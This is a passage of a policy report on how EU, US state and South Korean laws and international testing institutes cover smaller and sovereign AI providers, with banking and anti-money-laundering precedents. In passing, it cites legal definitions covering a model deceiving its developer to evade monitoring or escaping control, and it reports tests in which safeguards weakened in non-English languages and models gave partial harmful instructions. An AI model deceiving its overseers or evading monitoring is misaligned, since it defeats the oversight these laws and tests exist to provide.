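The three governments wanted their code of conduct to cover small companies too. An earlier proposal would have bound only the major providers, mainly American ones. The Decoder reports that the governments feared this would reduce trust in smaller European companies. They seem to have thought customers would prefer a provider with recognised safety obligations, even fairly weak ones.

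Competition can raise standards if buyers can judge safety and care about it. A hospital that asks every bidder for its error rates on real medical cases gives the bidders a reason to improve. The hospital is less likely to reward a company for stopping criminals from using its model, because most of the harm would fall on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, since companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

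Competitors can also copy each other's precautions, as OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's access for evaluators suggests. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described by UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, competitors respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each company is worth without it. With N equal companies, the prize must be more than N(N − 2) times that worth, which is 3 times for three companies but 80 times for ten. In a crowded race, one company's caution is therefore more likely to encourage the others to speed up.

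A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may call for regulation partly because it would free them from having to match less careful competitors. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers jointly own an insurance company, which would set minimum standards and enforce them among its members. This could work for a handful of developers that know each other, but probably not for fifty.

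A common rule may also need to cover speed. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories respond by also spending more on capability, which offsets part of the improvement. If they all keep to the pace that is best for them as a group, the chance falls to 6 percent.

### Banks and drug makers

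Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes banks less safe. Some think it leads banks to take bigger risks, because thinner profits leave them with less to lose. Others think it makes banks safer, because it lowers interest rates on loans, which makes borrowers more likely to repay. Studies of real banks have supported both sides.

So more competitors don't always mean lower standards. But banking is strictly supervised. Banks have to hold capital against losses and let inspectors see their books, which limits how much risk they can take to win customers. Researchers have also had many bank failures to study, but no comparable series of AI disasters. And banks don't usually compete in a winner-takes-all race.

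Drug companies are closer to the racing models, because the first to patent a valuable drug can earn enormous profits. They still spend years on clinical trials, mainly because they can't legally sell the drug without them. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 it has also required them to show that it works. A company that skips its trials doesn't reach the market sooner, so a competitor has no reason to copy it. The number of drug companies matters much less than the requirement that all of them get approval.

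A similar rule for AI would remove much of the incentive to skip tests, but it would be harder to enforce. A drug company has to manufacture its product and distribute it through pharmacies, where inspectors can find it. A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and no regulator can recall them afterward. Every country with a developer capable of training a dangerous model would therefore have to require approval before publication.

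## Which safety laws reach smaller providers?

The main AI safety laws apply chiefly to developers that train very large models, which most sovereign providers don't do. By contrast, a drug company with fifty employees has to prove that its product is safe, just as a large one does.

The EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have laws on powerful general-purpose models. All five laws use training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model) to decide which developers have safety duties. The three American laws also use revenue.

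| Law | Threshold | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audits | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations for documentation, 10²⁵ for safety duties | Risk assessment and mitigation above 10²⁵ | Serious incidents, above 10²⁵ | No annual audit | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties in force since August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
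| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published, for large developers | Within 15 days | None | Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Published, for large developers | Within 72 hours | None | Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Published, for large developers, from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Every year for large developers, from 2028 | Attorney General and the state emergency management agency | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
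| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, if the model is also state of the art and could cause widespread harm | Risk management programme, filed with the ministry | Within 24 hours | None | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |

### The American laws

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models throughout the country. The laws have two tiers: a "frontier developer" has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Alibaba's revenue would therefore count toward the threshold for a model from its Qwen team, however small the team.

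*California SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers also have to publish a safety framework, summarise their tests for catastrophic risks, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

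Under these laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A hospital's AI assistant giving thirty patients the wrong drug dose would not meet this definition.

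Smaller frontier developers have duties but face almost no penalties. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, but it has no civil penalty for a smaller one that fails to report an incident. New York's fines, which reach $3 million for repeat violations, also apply only to large developers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* points out that New York's law bars every frontier developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risks but doesn't provide for enforcing this against the smaller ones. But in California, safety employees at frontier developers of any size can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

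The Illinois law also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor unredacted copies of the developer's published documents and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer with a weak framework could probably pass by following it.

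Two of these laws may not cover publicly owned providers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, and the Illinois bill defines its scope in nearly the same way. A foreign government agency that trained and published a frontier model might therefore have no duties in either state. The EU's definition of a provider, by contrast, expressly includes public authorities.

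### The European and Korean laws

The EU's rules cover many more models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models. Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

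The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties apply whatever the company's revenue or nationality, as long as it supplies the model in the EU.

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare most of the technical documentation, because the Act treats a published model as fairly transparent. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so publishing a very powerful model doesn't exempt its developer from the safety duties.

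South Korea's rules for frontier models apply only to a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, represents the state of the art, and is capable of widespread and significant harm to life, safety or basic rights. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the developer of such a model needs a risk management programme, with quarterly assessments by people independent of the development and business teams. The developer must also report any safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train such a model.

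South Korea also has rules that don't depend on training compute. Anyone who offers a generative AI service has to tell users that it is AI and label what it produces. Companies whose AI has a significant effect in fields such as healthcare need a risk plan, human supervision and records of what they have done.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Many sovereign providers fine-tune a model that someone else trained. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that counts as a new provider must document the model, respect copyright and describe its data, but only for the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk,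 the company also takes on the safety duties for the modified model.

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would pass this test. Its *General FAQ* describes them as exceptional.

The test is easy to apply but may miss some dangerous changes, because removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so the Commission could still argue that a company that used less had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But the FAQ presents the figure as the rule, so a company that relied on it would have a reasonable defence. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the AI Act.

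South Korea's guidelines define modification more broadly than the European test, which counts computing operations. According to Eichen, a company may become responsible for a model if it retrains at least a third of the parameters, or if its fine-tuning changes what the model is for or how risky it is. A company can slightly adjust every parameter with a thousandth of the original computing power, which would meet the Korean parameter threshold but not the European one. Some fine-tuning methods that need less computing power leave nearly all the parameters unchanged and would meet neither threshold.

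### One company under all five laws

Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue downloads a powerful open-weight model that a large foreign developer trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company fine-tunes it for hospitals, using 10²³ operations, and runs it in a data centre in its own country. Most of its customers are local, but a few are in the EU, South Korea and the three American states.

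In the EU, the company would become the model's provider if its fine-tuning took more than 10²⁶ operations, a third of 3 × 10²⁶. It has used a thousandth of that threshold. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the fine-tuning cost about $139,000. Reaching the threshold would cost $139 million, nearly three times the company's revenue.

So the original developer remains responsible for the model and has to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The company may have separate duties as the provider of the hospital assistant, because the AI Act also has rules for products built on models.

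But the company could become responsible in two ways without spending $139 million. The first applies to a model with systemic risk, if the original developer kept secret how much computing power the training took and the company couldn't estimate it. The threshold would then fall to a third of 10²⁵ operations, which costs about $4.6 million at the same chip prices. A company of this size might well spend that much.

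The other is adapting a model that its developer doesn't want used in the EU. If the developer had supplied the model to the company outside the EU and had clearly ruled out its use inside it, the company would become the model's provider when it put the hospital assistant on the EU market. It would then have to carry out the safety duties for a model it didn't train, perhaps without the training data or the developer's test results. A small company would probably leave the EU market or choose another model.

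The American laws don't treat the company as a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning is a little less clear, because all three laws count its operations together with those of the original training. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. Illinois's wording is less explicit but probably means the same.

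Even if a court disagreed, the company would only have to publish the short report and report critical incidents, because its revenue is a tenth of the $500 million threshold for large developers. It could not be fined for failing to do either.

South Korea is the most likely of the five to regulate the company. The company has to tell Korean users that they are dealing with AI and label the assistant's output. If the assistant influences treatment, it may count as "high-impact" AI, in which case the company needs the risk plan, human supervision and records. Eichen notes that putting a general-purpose model into a high-impact system makes the company a developer rather than a user of AI under the rules for such systems. The company might also have to meet the frontier duties if the ministry thought the model was still state of the art.

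The company may also need a representative in South Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign company with no office there needs one if it reaches about $662 million in total revenue, about $6.6 million in AI revenue, or a million daily Korean users. A company that earned most of its $50 million from AI would easily pass the AI revenue threshold.

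IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that most companies that use AI escape significant responsibility under the law, because they need no separate measures if the original developer has met its obligations. Eichen describes a narrower exemption, which never covers human supervision or record-keeping and which a company loses if it materially modifies the model. On Eichen's reading, the company would have to do much of the compliance work itself.

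| Law | Duties of the company | Duties of the original developer | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any that apply to the hospital assistant as a product | Documentation, copyright policy, safety testing, incident reports, security | Test the adapted model for new systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | None | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Report an incident that only the company knows about |
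| New York RAISE Act | None | As in California, plus a disclosure statement to the state | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California, and audit the company |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Notices and labels; also risk plans, supervision and records if the assistant is high-impact | Risk management programme, incident reports | Report incidents at the company, unless it counts as the model's developer |

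If the company had customers only in Kenya, for example, none of the five laws would apply to it. The original developer would still have duties wherever it offered the model, and its safety tests might benefit Kenyan hospitals. But a Kenyan supervisor would need a Kenyan law to get the company's records.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The biggest gap in the American laws concerns how people use a model after its release. Suppose a criminal uses the company's service to attack a power grid. The original developer has to report the attack only if it finds out, and it can't see what happens on someone else's computers. The company may have the logs but has no duty to report. It could report voluntarily, since all three states accept reports from the public, but that would draw attention to its own failure.

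The definition of a critical safety incident also assumes that the developer runs the model. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. If another company runs the model and the model deceives that company to get around its monitoring, the incident might not count unless it also causes one of the listed harms.

Supervisors also can't use these laws to find companies that only host powerful models. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will help identify who trains the most powerful models, but neither state requires a company to register for hosting one.

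The original developer may have few duties too. Under the EU and American laws, publishing a model's weights counts as a release, so a large developer must finish its report by the time it publishes them. But a start-up with revenue of $300 million, below the $500 million threshold, would not need a framework or an audit in any of the three states, even if it published one of the world's most capable models.

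### Why laws have thresholds

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Half a person-year of compliance work would take up 1 percent of a year's labour at a company with fifty employees, but 0.01 percent at one with five thousand.

Thresholds also let supervisors focus on the few developers whose models could do the most harm. If every company that fine-tuned a model had to file a safety framework, officials might have thousands to read, most of them about models that summarise letters or answer questions about train times.

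Training compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before they start training. It is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. A model with a billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, the EU's lower threshold. Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴. A national model like this would have documentation duties in the EU, perhaps reduced because it is open-source, but would fall below every threshold for safety duties.

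The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt and argues for oversight based on performance instead. That would be lighter on harmless large models and stricter on dangerous small ones. But measuring performance requires testing, so a small company could have to pay for expensive tests just to find out whether the law applied to it.

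A powerful open-weight model can already fall below the thresholds. Many of the best ones use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computing power. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Unless later training added much to that total, the model would be just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk and at about a tenth of the American and Korean thresholds.

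If the company in the example had adapted this model instead, almost nobody would have safety duties for it. The American laws and South Korea's frontier rules would not apply to the original developer. In the EU, if the model was open-source, the developer would need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to find out about the danger first.

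### How thresholds age

Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A model could then be exempt from California's requirement for a safety framework despite being as capable and dangerous as one that is covered today.

Thresholds can also become too broad, because ordinary models may pass 10²⁶ operations as chips improve and developers spend more. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that, according to the Korean government, no model yet met that standard, though the government expected some soon. South Korea has partly solved this problem by also requiring a model to be state of the art, so older models should drop out without a change in the law. This added requirement does not extend the law to efficient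 models that never reach 10²⁶ operations.

Running models is getting cheaper even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This suggests that small hosts will soon be able to offer capabilities that only large companies can afford to offer widely today. The estimate doesn't show how soon dangerous models will fall below a training threshold, because it doesn't cover training costs.

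Revenue may therefore become a poorer guide to how many people rely on a company. If prices fell as fast as costs, a company with revenue still at $50 million a year from now could sell as much AI of today's capability as a company with $650 million sells now. Prices may not fall that fast, and customers may prefer to pay for better models. But even a much smaller fall would let a company serve all of a country's hospitals while staying far below $500 million in revenue.

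California's legislators expected some of these problems. They acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on the advice, which could take longer than the eight months in which the computing requirement halves.

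The Commission can respond more quickly because it can designate individual models and rewrite its own guidelines. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, but the legislature would probably have to change the thresholds. The federal government may also challenge all three state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects New York's and California's to be prime targets of President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws that he considers too burdensome.

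### Voluntary standards

Some sovereign providers have promised to do more than the law requires. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release models whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. They included France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42, as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Naver, Cohere and G42 had published frameworks by early 2025. Mistral was not on METR's list that year of twelve companies with published frameworks.

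Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code supplements the law, whereas France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of a law. Mistral, Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha were among the first to sign in the summer of 2025, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice* reported. Some small European companies were therefore more willing to accept the whole code than two of the richest American developers.

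Some small providers score higher than larger ones in outside ratings. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024 gave Aleph Alpha 75 points out of 100 and Mistral 55, compared with 49 for OpenAI. But the index measures how much companies disclose, and a company can be very open about a model it has barely tested.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies on safety more directly. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta and xAI got Ds despite their size. China's DeepSeek and Z.ai also got Ds, and Alibaba got a D−. All eight companies were American or Chinese, so the index doesn't show how Mistral or Naver would compare.

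The grades still matter to sovereign providers that build on other companies' models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published popular open-weight models, and all four were in the bottom five. Their grades may be low partly because they publish less about their safety work than Anthropic does. But a host that adapts one of their models can't assume that the developer has already tested it, and neither the EU's code nor the Seoul promises require a host that trains nothing to do that testing.

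## Can national supervisors cover many providers between them?

A Kenyan supervisor can send inspectors to an AI company in Nairobi, but not to the Chinese developer of its base model or the American cloud company whose chips it rents. Officials in China and the United States could examine those companies, but may never have heard of the one in Nairobi. Each country could supervise the providers on its own territory and share what it learns with the others.

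Supervisors could share tests, so that one country examines a base model for the others. They could also share warnings about incidents and use their legal powers on each other's behalf, for example by ordering a domestic cloud company to cut off a customer that is causing harm abroad. Governments have made the most progress on sharing tests.

### The network of testing institutes

An international network of public bodies that test AI has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator.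 China isn't a member, though some sovereign providers build on Chinese models.

The network's members have only the powers that their own governments give them, and the network itself can't demand a model from a developer, fine a company or stop a service. The EU's AI Office has some of the strongest powers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and require developers to reduce risks. The office can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with their developers.

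Members also want different things from the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US testing centre, wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first joint guidance in July 2026. The guidance is for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the advice, which covers choosing tests, getting a model to perform at its best, keeping logs and making results comparable. Following it should help one country use another's results and avoid mismatches like the one between the Japanese and American tests of GLM-5.3.

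### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. They recorded their settings and used two different testing programs so that members could discuss how such choices affect results.

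In the second test, in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. A sovereign provider that adapts a model to a local language therefore can't rely on safety tests in English alone.

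The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that can use other software to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Britain led the work on hacking, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two models 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 percent.

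Those scores are less alarming than they look, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete one. In English, the agent failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks because it could not carry them out. The institutes also ran each test only once per language, so a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

The institutes also had two other models judge whether each agent had behaved safely, and compared their verdicts with those of people. One model's verdicts differed from people's in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 percent. The models' verdicts were usually too lenient, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automatic tests are the cheapest way to cover many providers, but on this evidence a Kenyan supervisor would still need people to check many of the results.

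### Who can repeat a test?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU each did so in one. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

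Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, including some on phishing and impersonation. It also translated tasks into Kiswahili and checked the results. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own tools. Canada had a similar role to Kenya's, which suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the records whether Kenya or Canada wanted to do more.

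A supervisor that can't rerun a test has to trust whoever ran it, and may be unable to check the model again after a local company changes it. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and judged only two of them highly independent. One of the two, a South African project, used university computers and some rented ones and had no outside funding, so independent testing doesn't always need a large budget. But none of the twelve had all the resources for continuous work: its own computers, a permanent team and funding for several years. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computers.

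The network has not published a joint test since the one on agents. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 involved only two of the network's members.

### Staff and budgets

DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030. DSIT reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models.

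The American centre has much less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) puts the centre's 2026 appropriation at $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million by including part of a two-year loan, and estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget.

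The centre may get more money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a request to raise the centre's funding to $28 million. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks the need is closer to $100 million.

The centre has other problems too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there, who are supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Other countries could use the centre's published tests of Chinese open-weight models for free, so they lose a source of test results when it stops publishing.

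The EU has strong powers but a modest staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

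| Institute | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £60 million a year |
| The American centre | "Tiny" (ABC News) | $10 million in fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with the loan |
| EU AI Office | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Kenya's institute | A permanent team | No dedicated computers on the public record |

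hey.paris, a personal blog, gives Australia's commitment to its institute as A$29.9 million. The network therefore has a few members that can test frontier models and others that mainly contribute languages and local knowledge. It may be able to cover base models this way, since there are not many of them. The hosts are a different matter, because each country has to inspect its own.

### The bank that no supervisor saw whole

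Banking supervisors learned in 1991 how badly dividing supervision among countries can fail. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had branches in about 70 countries. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, the other was in the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the group from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for the Luxembourg bank, but nearly all the group's business took place elsewhere. Until 1987, the two main banks had different auditors.

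BCCI's managers used this structure to hide enormous losses. They invented loans, left deposits off the books and moved money around the group, so a supervisor looking at one part could not see what was wrong with the whole. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries began meeting as a "college" to share information, but none of them had taken charge of the entire group. After BCCI's auditor reported massive fraud to the Bank of England, authorities in several countries shut the bank down together on 5 July 1991.

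Better information sharing might not have been enough. In 1992, Lord Justice Bingham's official British inquiry criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing the warning signs it already had.

The main remedy was consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines a banking group as a whole, including its foreign operations. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, had already recommended this, and in July 1992 it issued four minimum standards. The table shows what each might mean for AI.

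| Standard for banks | Possible version for AI | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| A capable home supervisor oversees the whole group | The country where a developer is based leads the testing of its models | Hosts of an open-weight model are separate companies, not branches of the developer |
| Home and host countries both consent before a bank opens abroad | Both consent before a developer runs a closed model in a foreign data centre | Anyone can download published weights without consent |
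| The home supervisor can get information from foreign branches | The lead supervisor gets incident reports from hosts in other countries | Hosts may keep no logs, and privacy law may limit what they can send |
| A host country can restrict or refuse a bank if the other standards are not met | A country can stop domestic hosts from offering a model that nobody has properly tested | People can still run the model privately |

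The Basel standards had no legal force, but countries wrote similar rules into law. An American law of 1991 made it hard for a foreign bank to open a branch in the United States unless its home country supervised the whole group. An EU directive of 1995 required a bank to have its head office in the country where it was registered. Banks from a country with weak supervision could therefore lose access to rich markets, which gave the country a reason to supervise them better.

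Consolidated supervision would suit a company like OpenAI that trains a closed model and runs it in several countries. One supervisor could see the training, the safety tests and the misuse reports from every site, and pass on what each of the other countries needed. This would be harder with thirty independent hosts of Kimi K3, because they have no common owner and the developer may not know who they are. To gather the same information about the hosts, their supervisors would have to agree which of them keeps the list of hosts and collects the incident reports.

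### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a precedent involving many more countries. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and about 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Assessors from other countries visit each jurisdiction and give it separate marks for its laws and for how well they work.

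The FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat those countries' customers more cautiously. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being put on the "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

This pressure has been much better at changing laws than at changing results. In its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF gave these figures:

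- 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 recommendations into their laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012.
- 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate marks for how well banks and other private companies prevented money laundering and terrorist financing.
- 52 percent had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were effective at it.

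Finding out which base model a host runs is rather like finding out who really owns a company. At most about one in six of the countries with adequate laws on identifying company owners were getting good results. A network of AI supervisors that only checked whether each country had passed a law might greatly overestimate how much its members knew.

Money is also easier to trace than a model. When a customer transfers money between banks, both banks normally have a record, and the sender's balance falls. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and may leave no record. Investigators can freeze or return stolen money, but nobody can recover every copy of a file. A bank cut off by the rest of the world soon has trouble making foreign payments, while an AI host that is cut off can keep running the model it already has.

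Chips are more like money in this respect. They are expensive, only a few companies make them, and each one can be in only one place at a time. The FATF's methods would therefore work better for large data centres than for models.

### Accepting another country's audit

Supervisors could save a lot of work by accepting each other's audits, an arrangement called mutual recognition. If hosts in 20 countries all use the same 10 base models and each country tests every model, the supervisors run 200 tests. If they all accepted a single test of each model, they would run only 10, or 20 if a second institute checked every result. The extra checks seem worth having, because Japan's institute came close to badly underestimating GLM-5.3.

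The network's guidance makes this easier but doesn't oblige any member to accept another's results. Medicine regulators offer a model for the next step. An agreement lets the United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The American regulator first assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states, finishing in 2019. AI supervisors would similarly need to examine one another's methods, staff and independence, presumably including the American centre's informal reporting to the White House.

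Mutual recognition also requires supervisors to show each other enough evidence. Canada's institute, in a post that the AI Security Institute summarises, argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help attackers or spoil later tests. Supervisors could share some of those details privately, though a country may not want to give its best hacking tests to nine others.

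Supervisors learn little about a host in Lima from an audit of a host in Nairobi, so mutual recognition of host audits would mainly help companies that sell across borders. A South Korean provider with customers in Europe, for example, might need one inspection instead of two.

### Checking cloud customers across borders

Sharing information gives a supervisor no leverage over an AI provider or a country that refuses to cooperate. Supervisors could get that leverage through compute providers. Heim and colleagues propose a scheme in which compute providers would check who their large customers are, acting as record keepers and enforcers as well as suppliers. Airlines already do something similar for governments when they verify passengers' identities and, in some cases, must refuse to let people board.

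The checks need to cross borders for the same reason as in the BCCI case. Suppose a law requires compute providers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that splits a run of that size equally among data centres in five countries uses only 2 × 10²⁵ in each. Each compute provider can then honestly report that it saw nothing above the threshold.

A country that joins would learn about large customers abroad whose models might affect it. Members could give countries a stronger incentive to join by making membership a condition for buying advanced chips. But Heim and colleagues warn that the checks might make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. Those governments are buying sovereign AI partly to stop American companies from learning what they do.

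After a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, Stanford FSI reported that many people think the US government lacks the capacity and planning to run a complex international AI strategy. A system of customer checks would depend heavily on that government. Based on March 2025 figures, a scheme with every country except China would have covered about 85 percent of AI supercomputing performance, but one without the United States would have covered at most 25 percent.

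If a few countries with small data centres stayed out of the scheme, they would probably not attract many frontier training runs at first. They could still attract hosts, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The scheme would therefore be much better at finding new frontier developers than at finding everyone who uses their published models.

### Frontier access in return for safety commitments

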